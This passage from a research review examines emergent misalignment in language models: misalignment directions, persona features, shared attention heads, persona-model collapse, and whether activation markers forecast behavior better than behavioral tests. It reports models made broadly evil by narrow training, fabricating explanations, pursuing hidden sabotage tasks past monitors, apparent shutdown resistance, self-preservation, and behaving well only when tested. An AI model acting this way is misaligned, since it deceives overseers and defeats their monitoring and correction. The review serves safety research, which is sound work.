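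The results are evidence against a single evil feature, at least in Gemma 2 9B. On the same prompt, its three strongest features produced a wish for the whole world to worship the speaker, strict rules about gender, and a call for mass mobilization. Steering against the features that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably restore alignment across the three training domains, while steering against a different Gemma 2 feature cut the misalignment rate to about 1% in all three. Vetter and colleagues suggest that steering against a feature restores alignment when the feature matches the mechanism behind that model's misalignment, which implies that there is more than one such mechanism.

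### A structure that exists before the harm

These studies found their directions and features by comparing models after harmful training. Nadaf looked for the structure before any such training, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf gave the model the same reply after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the reply was identical, the difference in activations reflected the model's representation of the speaker. Ordinary persona vectors compare two different sets of replies, so they also pick up differences in what the replies say.

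Nadaf did this in four domains, including code, and kept the four main directions of difference in each. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of directions span the same space, the sets from different domains overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random sets. Style contrasts, such as formal against casual, overlapped even more (0.80), so overlap alone doesn't identify a disposition. But 82% of the space that the four persona sets shared lay outside the corresponding style space, so style doesn't account for most of it.

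Nadaf then removed these persona directions from the activations at every step of a harmful fine-tune. Misalignment was 27.7% without the intervention, 0.0% with it, and 27.5% when random directions were removed instead. Adding the persona directions to the untouched model gradually raised its misalignment to 45.4%, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect. A vector evidently doesn't have to come from a misaligned model to make an ordinary one misbehave, although the "evil" vector in the 53-trait audit did.

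The removal result is hard to interpret because the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behavior. Its score for following the training examples fell from 0.90 to zero. The intervention may have stopped the model from representing any kind of bad adviser, leaving no narrow behavior to generalize. Nadaf adds that both scores come from the same alignment ratings, so we can't use them to tell which explanation is right. Removing the directions after training, when the model had already learned the narrow behavior, eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

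Nadaf also found little misaligned behavior after fine-tuning the model on insecure code, with 1.8% to 5.2% of replies misaligned. The same code with an educational framing gave 4.5% to 8.0%, whereas Betley and colleagues found that this framing reduced misalignment in GPT-4o. Nadaf's strongest causal results therefore concern harmful advice in one model.

### Do the fine-tunes share attention heads?

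Similar directions could still come from different parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested this in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* by fine-tuning three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on bad medical advice, reckless financial tips and suggestions for extreme sports. They computed a misalignment direction for each version, then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original. They ranked 368 heads by how far this moved the original model's activations towards the misalignment direction at layer 23.

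Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If the lists were random, the expected number of heads common to all three would be about 0.001, so the overlap isn't a coincidence. It could still partly reflect heads that matter in almost every task, as in Pandey's controls for sycophancy. Haseeb and Tahir also computed all three directions from the same pairs of aligned and misaligned replies, all written by the medical model, which would make the directions more alike.

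To test the heads' effect on behavior, the researchers replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. For comparison, they did the same with random heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned replies, no change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
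| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The effect is large for finance and sports and weaker for medicine. Coherence didn't fall, so the selected heads seem to contribute to misalignment. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 replies to each, and replaced two heads per model that weren't common to all three models.

Haseeb and Tahir also tested whether the three shared heads have the same effect in different fine-tuned models. They inserted the heads' outputs from one model into another and measured how much of the heads' usual contribution this restored to the second model's preference for misaligned replies over aligned ones. A value of 1 means that the inserted outputs worked as well as the model's own. The averages ranged from 0.59, for medical outputs in the financial model, to 1.19, for sports outputs in the medical model, so the heads are partly interchangeable. The test used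 fixed replies, though, and doesn't show that swapping the heads' outputs would keep a model equally misaligned when it writes its own replies.

The study adds evidence for a common mechanism in models trained on harmful advice. It doesn't show whether models trained on insecure code share that mechanism, because none of the three models was trained on it. The finding also can't be extended to other base models, where "layer 21, head 4" wouldn't refer to the same component.

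### When the training data changes format

Li and colleagues suspected that the directions found in earlier work looked alike because the training sets shared a format. Medical, financial and sports advice all came as a user's question and a chatty answer. They therefore rewrote some datasets in a different format, turning a harmful answer about blood donation into a Python function containing the same bad rule, and insecure code into a conversation in which the user asks how to check web addresses. Converting advice or chat into code reduced misalignment. Across all the models and datasets tested, the code versions were on average 52.5% less effective at causing misalignment than the advice versions.

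They then computed misalignment directions for models trained on different datasets. The table gives cosine similarities averaged over layers for Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. Training on the "aesthetic" data, which consists of unpopular tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can also cause emergent misalignment.

| Model | Training data compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
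| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

The directions for medical advice and a taste for bad music are closer to each other than those for two versions of the same medical advice, even though the first two have little content in common. This suggests that the format may matter more than the subject.

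Low similarity is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, as the nearly perpendicular preference probes showed. Noise could also lower the similarity. If two estimated directions share a true signal of length s and each has independent noise of length n, their cosine similarity is about s²/(s² + n²), which is 0.5 when signal and noise are equal. Code-format training produces fewer misaligned replies, and a direction estimated from fewer replies is noisier. This might account for part of the drop to 0.46, but the noise would have to be much larger than the signal to bring the similarity near zero.

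The ablation test is stronger evidence that the two models' misalignment comes from different directions. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned replies 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. If both models owed their misalignment to the same direction, ablating either estimate of it should have lowered the rate.

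The increase may come from how ablation works. Ablation sets every reply's score on the direction to zero, which lowers positive scores but raises negative ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that evil replies average 4 on the insecure-code direction and ordinary replies average −2. Ablation would move the ordinary replies towards the evil ones. More than 95% of the medical model's replies were not misaligned, so this harm could outweigh the benefit of lowering the evil replies' scores. If so, the insecure-code direction would still be related to misalignment in the medical model. Another possibility is that the direction carries something else that keeps the model well behaved. Ablating a random direction as a control would help, but the comparison includes only the two directions and a baseline without ablation. It also covers one model and one pair of training sets, and doesn't test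 the medical direction on the insecure-code model.

Li and colleagues also argue that models with emergent misalignment haven't adopted a general evil persona. They compared models trained on insecure code with the same base models given a system prompt to be evil. The trained models were most evil on prompts whose activations, before any fine-tuning, were close to those of the training data. The correlation between this distance and how evil the responses were was −0.75 on average across four models, but only −0.08 for the prompted models. Some of the misalignment can therefore be predicted from a prompt's activations, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

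The average of −0.08 combines −0.66 for Olmo, almost the same as the trained version's −0.65, with +0.69 for Gemma. The prompted models were also far more evil overall, averaging 50 out of 100 against 28 for the trained models, perhaps because an explicit order to be evil applies in every situation. The comparison is evidence against a complete change of character, but it doesn't rule out a character that appears more readily in familiar surroundings, which would be a stable response pattern of the kind Mischel and Shoda described.

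However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that harmful training shifts activations in moderately to highly similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The effects of narrow training therefore extend beyond its topic, though they weaken as prompts get further from it.

### Have the characters collapsed?

The accounts above assume that the model still has a working set of characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training also damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct and consistent, which they call persona-model collapse. This collapse could happen with or without a shift towards a nasty character.

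To test it, they had models answer a questionnaire on moral values while playing 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. Each character rated 30 statements ten times on a scale from 0 to 5. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 73% of its answers, up from 19%. Three other models also moved towards the extremes. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent, and the average consistency score fell by 75% across the four models.

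Much of this came from fine-tuning in general. After training on secure code, GPT-4o gave extreme answers 48% of the time, and consistency in the four models fell by 60% on average. Insecure code did more damage in every model, but it lowered consistency by only 15 percentage points more than secure code did, much less than the headline figure. The drop in consistency is probably not just a loss of ability. None of the models did detectably worse on a general knowledge test after insecure-code training, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a lookup task that required the same kind of one-number answer.

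Costa and Vicente also looked for collapse in the activations of one model, Qwen3-235B, while it read 1,000 character descriptions. They measured how many directions carry the variation between characters, using the participation ratio

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one direction. If four directions have a variance of 1 each, the ratio is 4. Moving all the characters towards evil by the same amount changes none of the variances, so a fall in the ratio is evidence of something other than a uniform shift. At the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after insecure-code training than in the original model, and about 7 percentage points of this were in excess of the change from secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the excess was only half a point. The comparison also has a single training run per condition.

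The ratio can fall without the characters becoming harder to tell apart. In the example with four directions, suppose training raises one variance from 1 to 4 and leaves the others alone. The ratio falls from 4 to 49/19, about 2.6, although the characters are now further apart. Costa and Vicente's behavioral results fit this possibility. After insecure-code training, the characters' mean answers were on average 70% more spread out, whereas a collapse would normally bring them closer together. Training may have stretched a single axis, perhaps one from good to evil, and pushed each character towards one of its ends. That would be consistent with the persona features that Wang and colleagues found.

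Costa and Vicente also argue against a simple change of character by comparing moral ratings. The original models rated care and fairness as unimportant when told to play toxic characters, whereas most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, rated nearly every moral value as important. The trained models don't resemble the toxic characters tested, but their high ratings could also come from a tendency to give extreme ratings.

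### What would change each side's mind

Most of the published results don't conflict when grouped by training data. For training on advice and ordinary chat, Li and colleagues' similarities of 0.77 and 0.80 are close to those of Soligo and colleagues, and the heads that Haseeb and Tahir found are consistent with them. The results conflict for training on code. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o models trained on both insecure code and bad advice, but Li and colleagues found almost no similarity between the two in Olmo.

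Both can be right if the directions share a feature that is a small part of each. Suppose training on advice shifts three activation values by (1, 3, 0), training on code shifts them by (1, 0, 3), and the first value represents the toxic persona. The cosine similarity of the two shifts is only 0.1, yet both strengthen the persona. A sparse autoencoder could find this shared feature, which a comparison of whole directions would miss. This would explain the low similarity, but not why misalignment rose when Li and colleagues ablated the insecure-code direction.

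A common cause can also produce different behaviors. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and separately scored eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. Models with similar overall misalignment rates had very different mixes of misbehavior. A marker that tracked one general "evil" quantity could therefore give two models the same score even if one lies more and the other gives more dangerous advice.

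A better test of the disagreement over code would train one base model on the same harmful content, once as advice and once as code, and adjust the training until both versions were misaligned equally often. The researchers would then ablate each version's own direction, the other version's direction and random directions, and measure both the broad misalignment and the narrow behavior the training taught. Supporters of a single mechanism should change their minds if ablating each version's own direction restored alignment and ablating the other's never did. Li and colleagues have shown this for only one of the two versions, and with unequal misalignment rates.

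If a feature chosen from the advice model alone reduced misalignment in the code model about as well as the code model's own direction, that would be a good reason to abandon the view that the mechanism depends on the data. The code model would have to keep writing insecure code after the intervention. Otherwise, the intervention might have worked simply by making the model forget its training, as may have happened in Nadaf's experiment.

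Costa and Vicente suggest testing whether persona-model collapse causes misalignment by adding a second objective to the harmful training that keeps the model's in-character answers the same as before. If the model still became broadly misaligned with its characters intact, collapse would be a side effect. If the model learned to write insecure code but did not become broadly misaligned, collapse would look like part of the cause.

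## Does a marker predict behavior better than a behavioral test?

Research on emergent misalignment has mostly focused on what makes a model misbehave. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how it will behave in untested situations. Developers usually predict this with a behavioral test. They run the model on a set of prompts, have a person or another model judge the replies, and assume that later replies will be similar. A marker requires access to the model's activations and takes some work to build, so it is worth building only if it predicts behavior better than the test does.

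### A fair contest

Suppose the developer has 50 variants of one model and wants to forecast how much each will flatter users in 100 new scenarios. She could run every variant on 20 other scenarios and have a judge rate the replies. She could read a flattery marker at the last token of each new prompt, before the variant writes anything. Or she could have a separate language model, called a text-only monitor, read each new prompt and estimate how likely a flattering reply is.

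The text-only monitor gets the same prompt whichever variant will answer it, so it can forecast only which scenarios bring out flattery. The behavioral sample gives one average per variant, so it can forecast only which variants flatter most. The marker could forecast both, as well as the interaction between them, such as a variant that flatters novelists but is frank about tax plans. A single correlation over all 5,000 combinations of variant and scenario would mix these three kinds of forecast together, so she should score variants, scenarios and the interaction separately.

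It is easy to make the text-only forecast too weak. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether activations can forecast later events in a story, avoids this by using the same stories, targets and fitting procedure for its text predictors as for its activation probes. The text stops at the exact character where the researchers read the activation, and the text embeddings have 3,072 dimensions to reduce the probes' advantage in size. The researchers conclude that activations forecast better only if they outperform two different methods of embedding the text. Even then, the result only shows an advantage over those embeddings, since a better predictor using the same text might close the gap.

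The developer should also choose the marker's layer before she looks at the new scenarios. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene or hold back, chooses the layer within the training data, because picking the best layer on the test data would exaggerate how much the activations reveal.

### Forecasting an act and catching it

The marker also has to be measured on tokens that precede the behavior. If a reply begins "What a brilliant plan" and the marker score rises on those words, the score reflects flattery that is already in the text. That may be useful for stopping the reply partway through, but it isn't a prediction, and anyone reading the text would have noticed the flattery too.

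In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein, because the model hated humans. This cut the share of lists that included the obvious choice from more than 99% to between 8% and 26%. When the researchers asked why that choice was missing, the models mentioned the inserted reason in 1% to 18% of cases, depending on the model, and usually made up a harmless one. Directions related to sycophancy and deception were strongly active while the models wrote these explanations.

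This is reasonable evidence that the directions are related to fabrication. But they were measured when the model was already fabricating, and someone reading both the reasoning and the explanation could have spotted the mismatch. To show that the directions predict fabrication, the researchers would have to measure them at the end of the question and check whether higher scores preceded more made-up answers. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also reports high AUROCs from replies that the model had already written.

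### What a second measure adds

Suppose that, across many model variants, a behavioral test correlates 0.6 with how much the variants later flatter users, and an activation marker correlates 0.5. The test is the better predictor, since it explains 36% of the variation (0.6²) and the marker explains 25%. But a developer can use both, so she needs to know the marker's incremental prediction, which is how much it improves the forecast when added to the test.

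The best weighted combination of two predictors explains a share of the variation equal to

(r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the predictors' correlations with later behavior and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. If the test and the marker correlate at 0.7, the share is (0.36 + 0.25 − 0.42) / 0.51 = 0.37, so the marker adds almost nothing. If they correlate at only 0.2, it is (0.36 + 0.25 − 0.12) / 0.96 = 0.51. The marker is equally accurate by itself in both cases, but in the first it mostly repeats what the test has already shown.

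A less accurate marker can be more useful alongside a behavioral test if it overlaps less with the test. A marker that correlates only 0.3 with later behavior, but not at all with the test, raises the share of variance explained from 0.36 to 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45. Some common ways of building markers reduce this benefit. For example, choosing a layer because its scores match a judge's ratings selects for agreement with a behavioral test, so the marker looks better but adds less to the test's predictions.

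A marker should also be compared with a longer test. Suppose the test in the example uses 10 prompts, and a perfectly reliable version would correlate 0.8 with later behavior. By the Spearman-Brown formula, 20 prompts would explain 0.46 of the variation in later behavior, and 40 would explain 0.54. Doubling the test improves prediction much more than adding the redundant marker. Adding the more independent marker improves it about as much as tripling the test to 30 prompts, which takes very little extra work for most traits.

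Markers are more attractive for behavior that tests rarely bring out, even with more prompts. If a model does something terrible in one conversation out of 10,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. Tests also miss bad behavior in a model that behaves well whenever it appears to be under test. But in both cases, the developer has few examples of the behavior to check the marker against.

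Studies also need to be large enough to detect the gain. By a standard power calculation, a study needs about 400 variants for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 0.36 to 0.37, but only about 30 to detect the rise to 0.51. A small study that finds no gain can rule out a large contribution from the marker but not a modest one.

### What the prompt gives away

A model's activations on a prompt can contain a good deal of information about how it will respond. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes on activations from the input tokens alone to predict the answer a model would reach after writing out its reasoning. When the probe was confident, their system skipped the reasoning and returned the predicted answer. On 27 text classification datasets, this reduced computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4%. The probes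 could also predict when a model would decline to answer or ignore the required format. These are narrow behaviors with clear labels, and a broad disposition such as flattery is probably harder to predict.

Forecasts of whether a reply will be safe are much weaker before the model starts reasoning. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) trained probes on different amounts of a model's written reasoning and measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught. F1 rose steadily from about 50 with no reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. If safe and unsafe replies were equally common, random guessing would also score 50, so the probe may have had almost no useful information before the reasoning began.

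*Why2Speak* found something similar when it compared activation probes with a simple classifier that counts words in the prompt. The probes did only modestly better than the classifier before the model reasoned, but much better afterward, and the study concludes that information about the decision appears during reasoning. That seems right, but the second comparison is uneven because the classifier apparently still had only the prompt, while the probes used activations from after the reasoning. A text-only monitor that also read the reasoning might have done as well as the probes.

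Many markers come from replies, which makes them difficult to apply to prompt activations. Karny and colleagues applied such a marker to the prompt directly. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) instead trains a network to predict the reply's activations from the prompt's. It then takes a probe trained on real replies and applies it to the predicted activations. This method predicted behavior better than a probe applied directly to the prompt activations for all four groups of behavior tested, though some of the gains were small. Both methods are internal measures, so the comparison doesn't show whether either predicts behavior better than a behavioral test.

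Forecasts made from the prompt alone have limited accuracy, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Context–Answer Metamodels* samples four replies per prompt, and the direct probe must give all four the same score. Suppose a model flatters 80% of the time on half of the prompts and 20% of the time on the other half. A forecaster who knew these rates exactly would still have an AUROC of only 0.80 on individual replies. Researchers should estimate this limit by sampling several replies per prompt, because a marker with an AUROC of 0.78 in this example would be close to the best possible.

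### Forecasting damage from narrow training

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used prompt activations to predict which questions a model would answer harmfully after narrow training. Before the training, they recorded the activations on each test question in both the chat model and its base model. They projected each activation onto 150 random directions, squared the results, and fitted a regression to predict the average harmlessness of the replies after training from these 150 numbers. The table gives the share of variation explained (R²) on questions left out of the fit. The ranges cover both models and two ways of reading the prompt.

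| Narrow training | Test questions | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 1,414 general questions | 0.39–0.44 |
| Risky financial advice | 320 harmful questions | 0.46–0.52 |
| Insecure code | 320 harmful questions | 0.22–0.38 |

For the general questions, the typical error fell from about 26 points on a 100-point scale to about 20. The base model's harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about 0.3 with the scores after training, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Activations therefore seem to predict the damage better than earlier behavior does.

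The chat model's own behavior may be even less helpful, because it varies so little. On a separate set of 24 questions, its average harmlessness before training was between 97 and 100 for every question. After training on insecure code, the averages ranged from 74 to nearly 100. A behavioral test of the original model could hardly have revealed which questions would get more harmful answers after training. An internal measure has the most to add in cases like this.

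However, the comparison gives the activations an advantage, because the regression was fitted to the trained model's scores on other questions, while the base model's scores were used without any such fitting. The method therefore needs a damaged model before it can forecast anything, so a developer can't use it to predict the effects of a training run she hasn't started. That would require a regression fitted to one narrow training set to work on another, which the study doesn't test.

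The study also has no text-only baseline. Questions about money or weapons give a model more opportunity to do harm than questions about recipes, and their wording reveals the topic, so a regression on text embeddings might do as well. Gilg and colleagues included such a baseline in their study of preferences. Finally, the study used random directions rather than a trait marker, so its result shows that the activations contain useful information, but not that a persona vector for evil would capture it.

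### Steady scores and accurate ones

*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* also supports internal measures, because it reported steady results from one. The method prompts a model to show a Big Five trait and then to avoid it, and a judge rates both sets of replies from 0 to 100. The method then measures how far the model's activation under a neutral prompt lies along the line from the average activation without the trait to the average with it. The final score is the same fraction of the way between the two average ratings. For example, if the replies without the trait average 10, the replies with it average 90, and the neutral activation lies 30% of the way along, the score is 10 + 0.3 × 80 = 34.

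The researchers repeated every measurement with ten sets of prompts. The table shows the mean and standard deviation for four cases, along with scores from two standard questionnaires and a judge's ratings of free-form answers.

| Model and trait | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Judge, free-form answers | Activation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, extraversion | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
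| Qwen-2.5-7B, agreeableness | 75.0 ± 5.9 | 88.5 ± 4.2 | 93.3 ± 0.7 | 93.4 ± 0.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, conscientiousness | 62.5 ± 6.9 | 77.7 ± 5.2 | 97.7 ± 1.9 | 86.6 ± 0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, neuroticism | 42.5 ± 10.4 | 30.6 ± 8.9 | 12.1 ± 3.1 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

The activation method had the smallest spread for every trait and model. Its advantage was large for Qwen's extraversion and negligible for Qwen's agreeableness, which the judge already rated consistently. Some of this consistency may come from how the method computes its score, which always lies between two judge ratings of replies to prompts that demand a trait. Such replies tend to score near one end of the judge's scale, where ratings have little room to vary.

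A consistent score can still be wrong. For Llama's neuroticism, the activation method gave 32 and the judge's ratings of free-form answers gave 12. This gap is many times larger than the spread of either method's scores, so at least one method is a poor measure of how neurotic the replies are.

One possible reason is that the judge's ratings don't rise in a straight line with the activation. Replies might still seem calm when the activation is 30% of the way to the neurotic end, and become noticeably anxious only past the halfway point. The method would then report 34 in the earlier example, although a judge might give the replies 12. The method couldn't detect this, because the judge never rates the replies to the neutral prompt. The study acknowledges that neutral behavior may not lie on the line between the extremes, and it claims that the method reduces variation, not that its absolute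 values are correct.

Stability matters for prediction because an unreliable score can't correlate strongly with anything. But stability across prompts doesn't show which score, 12 or 32, better matches how often Llama sounds anxious with real users, or how the scores rank several models, so a forecasting study would have to check both.

### Asking the model about itself

Questionnaires are the easiest behavioral tests to run, but they would be a weak baseline for judging a marker. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models' self-reports predict their behavior. It compared Big Five questions with questions about a specific intention, such as whether the model means to turn over cards cautiously in an upcoming card game. Each model answered under about 54 settings, with different temperatures, random seeds and system prompt wordings.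 The correlations therefore measure whether a model's behavior changes along with its answers.

The Big Five answers predicted almost nothing, with correlations of at most 0.07 on tasks that measured risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. The specific questions did much better when they were in the same conversation as the task, with correlations of 0.22 for risk-taking, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.67 for honesty. But the model's answers were then still in its context when it started the task, so it may only have been staying consistent with them, which is similar to the problem with reading a marker from the reply.

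When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the link between the model's answers and its sycophantic behavior collapsed. So did the link between its sycophantic behavior in one conversation and in another with the same settings. But its behavior on a test of implicit bias was almost identical across conversations, and its behavior on the honesty task was partly consistent.

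Unstable behavior limits markers as well as behavioral tests. If the settings that make a model sycophantic today have no such effect tomorrow, there is no stable difference between the settings to predict. Stable differences may still exist between models or between situations, which this test did not compare. Researchers should therefore measure the target behavior twice and check that the results correlate before comparing a marker with a behavioral test.

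### The side effects of training

Training a model to have one trait can change others. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) called these side effects spillover and tried several ways of forecasting them. They studied 24 traits, including sycophancy, spitefulness and risk-taking, in three models with 9 to 120 billion parameters. They raised each trait in four ways: a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. A judge model then scored every trait again.

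They scored each forecast by its rank correlation with the spillover that fine-tuning actually caused, over all pairs of trained and measured traits.

| Forecast of fine-tuning spillover | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning in the other models | 0.71 |
| System prompt for the same trait, same model | 0.58 |
| Average effect of training on the other traits (drift) | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning, same model | 0.42 |
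| Claude Opus 5.5, an outside language model | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |
| Effect in the reverse direction | 0.18 |

The best forecast requires someone to have run the same training on other models. Forecasting from a system prompt takes much less work and does fairly well, but so does forecasting from drift, the change that fine-tuning tends to cause whatever trait is trained. If almost any fine-tuning makes a model less caring towards users, a forecast of "less caring" will often be right. Drift in Qwen3.5-9B moved it towards its base model. Across the 24 traits, the drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the two models.

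Drift can't explain which kinds of training have unusual effects, and some of these effects matter for safety. Training for cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training them to claim sentience increased self-preservation. Cooperation training also lowered agreeableness, although the pattern in human psychology predicted a rise.

None of these forecasts uses activations, so they are a baseline for a marker to beat. In one version of the task, the researchers told Claude to assume that trait directions in activation space govern spillover, but they gave it no activations. Its correlation stayed between 0.21 and 0.35 whichever theory they gave it.

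An appendix reports activation measurements made with an earlier version of the data and only Qwen3-8B's base model. For each of 24 fine-tuned versions, the researchers measured the average shift in activations on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosine similarities, from 0.09 to 0.84, because about half of the length of each shift came from a component shared by all 24 versions. This looks like an internal counterpart of drift.

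After removing that common component, Hunter and colleagues checked whether traits that move in opposite directions in behavior also shifted in opposite directions in the activations. Their activation shifts were no more opposed than those of random pairs of traits. In that earlier data, 23 of the 24 traits had formed six behavioral factors, or groups of traits that rise and fall together. Only one factor, empathy, reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict. In the main data, by contrast, three behavioral factors appeared in all three models with very similar makeup.

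So behavior had an orderly structure that the activation shifts mostly lacked. This counts against the idea that a map of trait directions would reveal spillover, but the test is limited. Neutral prompts may not activate most traits, and a shift averaged over prompts isn't a persona vector.

A more direct test would build a persona vector for each trait in the original model, then project each fine-tuned model's activation shift onto all 24 vectors. If the projection onto the spitefulness vector predicted the change in spiteful behavior, the developer could check a new fine-tune for 24 side effects with a few dozen prompts. The projection would have to predict better than drift does, and improve a forecast that already included drift and the system prompt. Here again, a second forecast adds less the more it overlaps with the first. Two forecasts that each correlate 0.58 with the outcome each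 explain 34% of the variation. Together they explain 45% if they correlate at 0.5 with each other, but only 35% if they correlate at 0.9.

### Probes against text monitors

Researchers have compared internal and text-only measures most directly in detecting deception and sabotage. According to *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026), Parrack and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes improve prediction by comparing text monitors alone with text monitors combined with a probe. The 2026 paper emphasizes the probes' weaknesses, including their reliance on spurious cues. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead list the work among the evidence that probes do at least as well as text monitors, but they describe the results of such comparisons overall as mixed. For example, internal methods gave no benefit to an AI agent that audits other models.

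In their own test, Hollinsworth and colleagues had models work as software agents and instructed some to pursue a hidden side task. After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and scored the activations under the answers yes and no. On one benchmark, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that read only the agent's actions. This means the probe put 1.3% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 2.3% for the monitor. On another benchmark, the AUROCs were 0.980 and 0.976. The probes also took far less compute to run.

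The text monitors could not read the agent's reasoning or its system prompt, and some of the strongest commercial models are missing from part of the comparison because they blocked too many requests. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately withheld the reasoning because future models may not reason in readable text. A developer whose model still does would want to know whether the probe adds anything to a monitor that reads the reasoning.

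The test also measures detection rather than prediction, and its scoring would penalize a probe that predicted the sabotage. Steps count as positive only from the point where the agent starts on the side task. If a probe's score rose five steps earlier, as the agent was about to begin, those five high scores would count as false alarms, though they would be the most valuable ones for a developer who wants to stop the sabotage. The rule does have the benefit of penalizing a probe that only detects the agent's instructions. The agent has these from the start, so such a probe would score every step highly and do badly on the early ones.

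Researchers could turn this into a forecasting test by discarding every step from the start of the side task onwards. They would then use the probe and the text monitor to predict, from the earlier steps alone, which agents would sabotage the work. They should give the agents an incentive to misbehave instead of an order, as in Luikham's spontaneous condition, so that the probe and monitor don't just detect the order.

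### When the behavioral test is wrong

A behavioral test usually also supplies the outcome that the marker has to predict, so its faults affect both sides of the comparison. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) documented several such faults in *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on humanlike misbehavior. When they scored the same replies from fine-tuned models with different judge models and slightly different cutoff rules, the share of misaligned replies ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. One study could therefore report more than three times as much misalignment as another even if the models wrote the same replies.

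Gupta and colleagues also examined DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios for testing whether models deceive. Its creators reported that human raters agreed with its labels 97.1% of the time. Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of the scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to decide whether a reply was deceptive, so raters may have agreed on some labels without enough information to justify them.

Such faults in the labels limit how well any marker can score. Suppose that 18% of the labels are coin flips and the rest are correct. About 9% of all labels will then be wrong, and if lies and honest replies are equally common, a marker that detected lies perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.91. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the marker misses some lies.

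Behavioral tests can also mislead about why a model behaves as it does. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent replies then counted as misaligned. The cause could be a general loss of safety training, in which case a low reading on a marker for an evil persona might be correct. They also cite work on models that appeared to resist being shut down, where much of the behavior came from ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. A marker for self-preservation that predicted this behavior would be suspect.

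Using the same judge to score the behavioral test and later behavior can also favor the test. Suppose the judge tends to mistake long, warm replies for flattery, and some variants write more of them. The same error then affects both scores. If, across variants, real flattery has a variance of 1, the judge's error 0.5 and random noise 0.5, the test will correlate at 1.5/2 = 0.75 with later behavior. If a different judge scores the later behavior, with unrelated errors of the same variance, the correlation falls to 1/2 = 0.5.

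A marker doesn't benefit from a shared judge unless that judge also chose the replies used to build it, which is how researchers usually build persona vectors. For a fair comparison, people or an unrelated judge would have to rate the later behavior. Hunter and colleagues rescored 1,200 replies with a second judge, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.92 overall but as low as 0.69 for individual traits.
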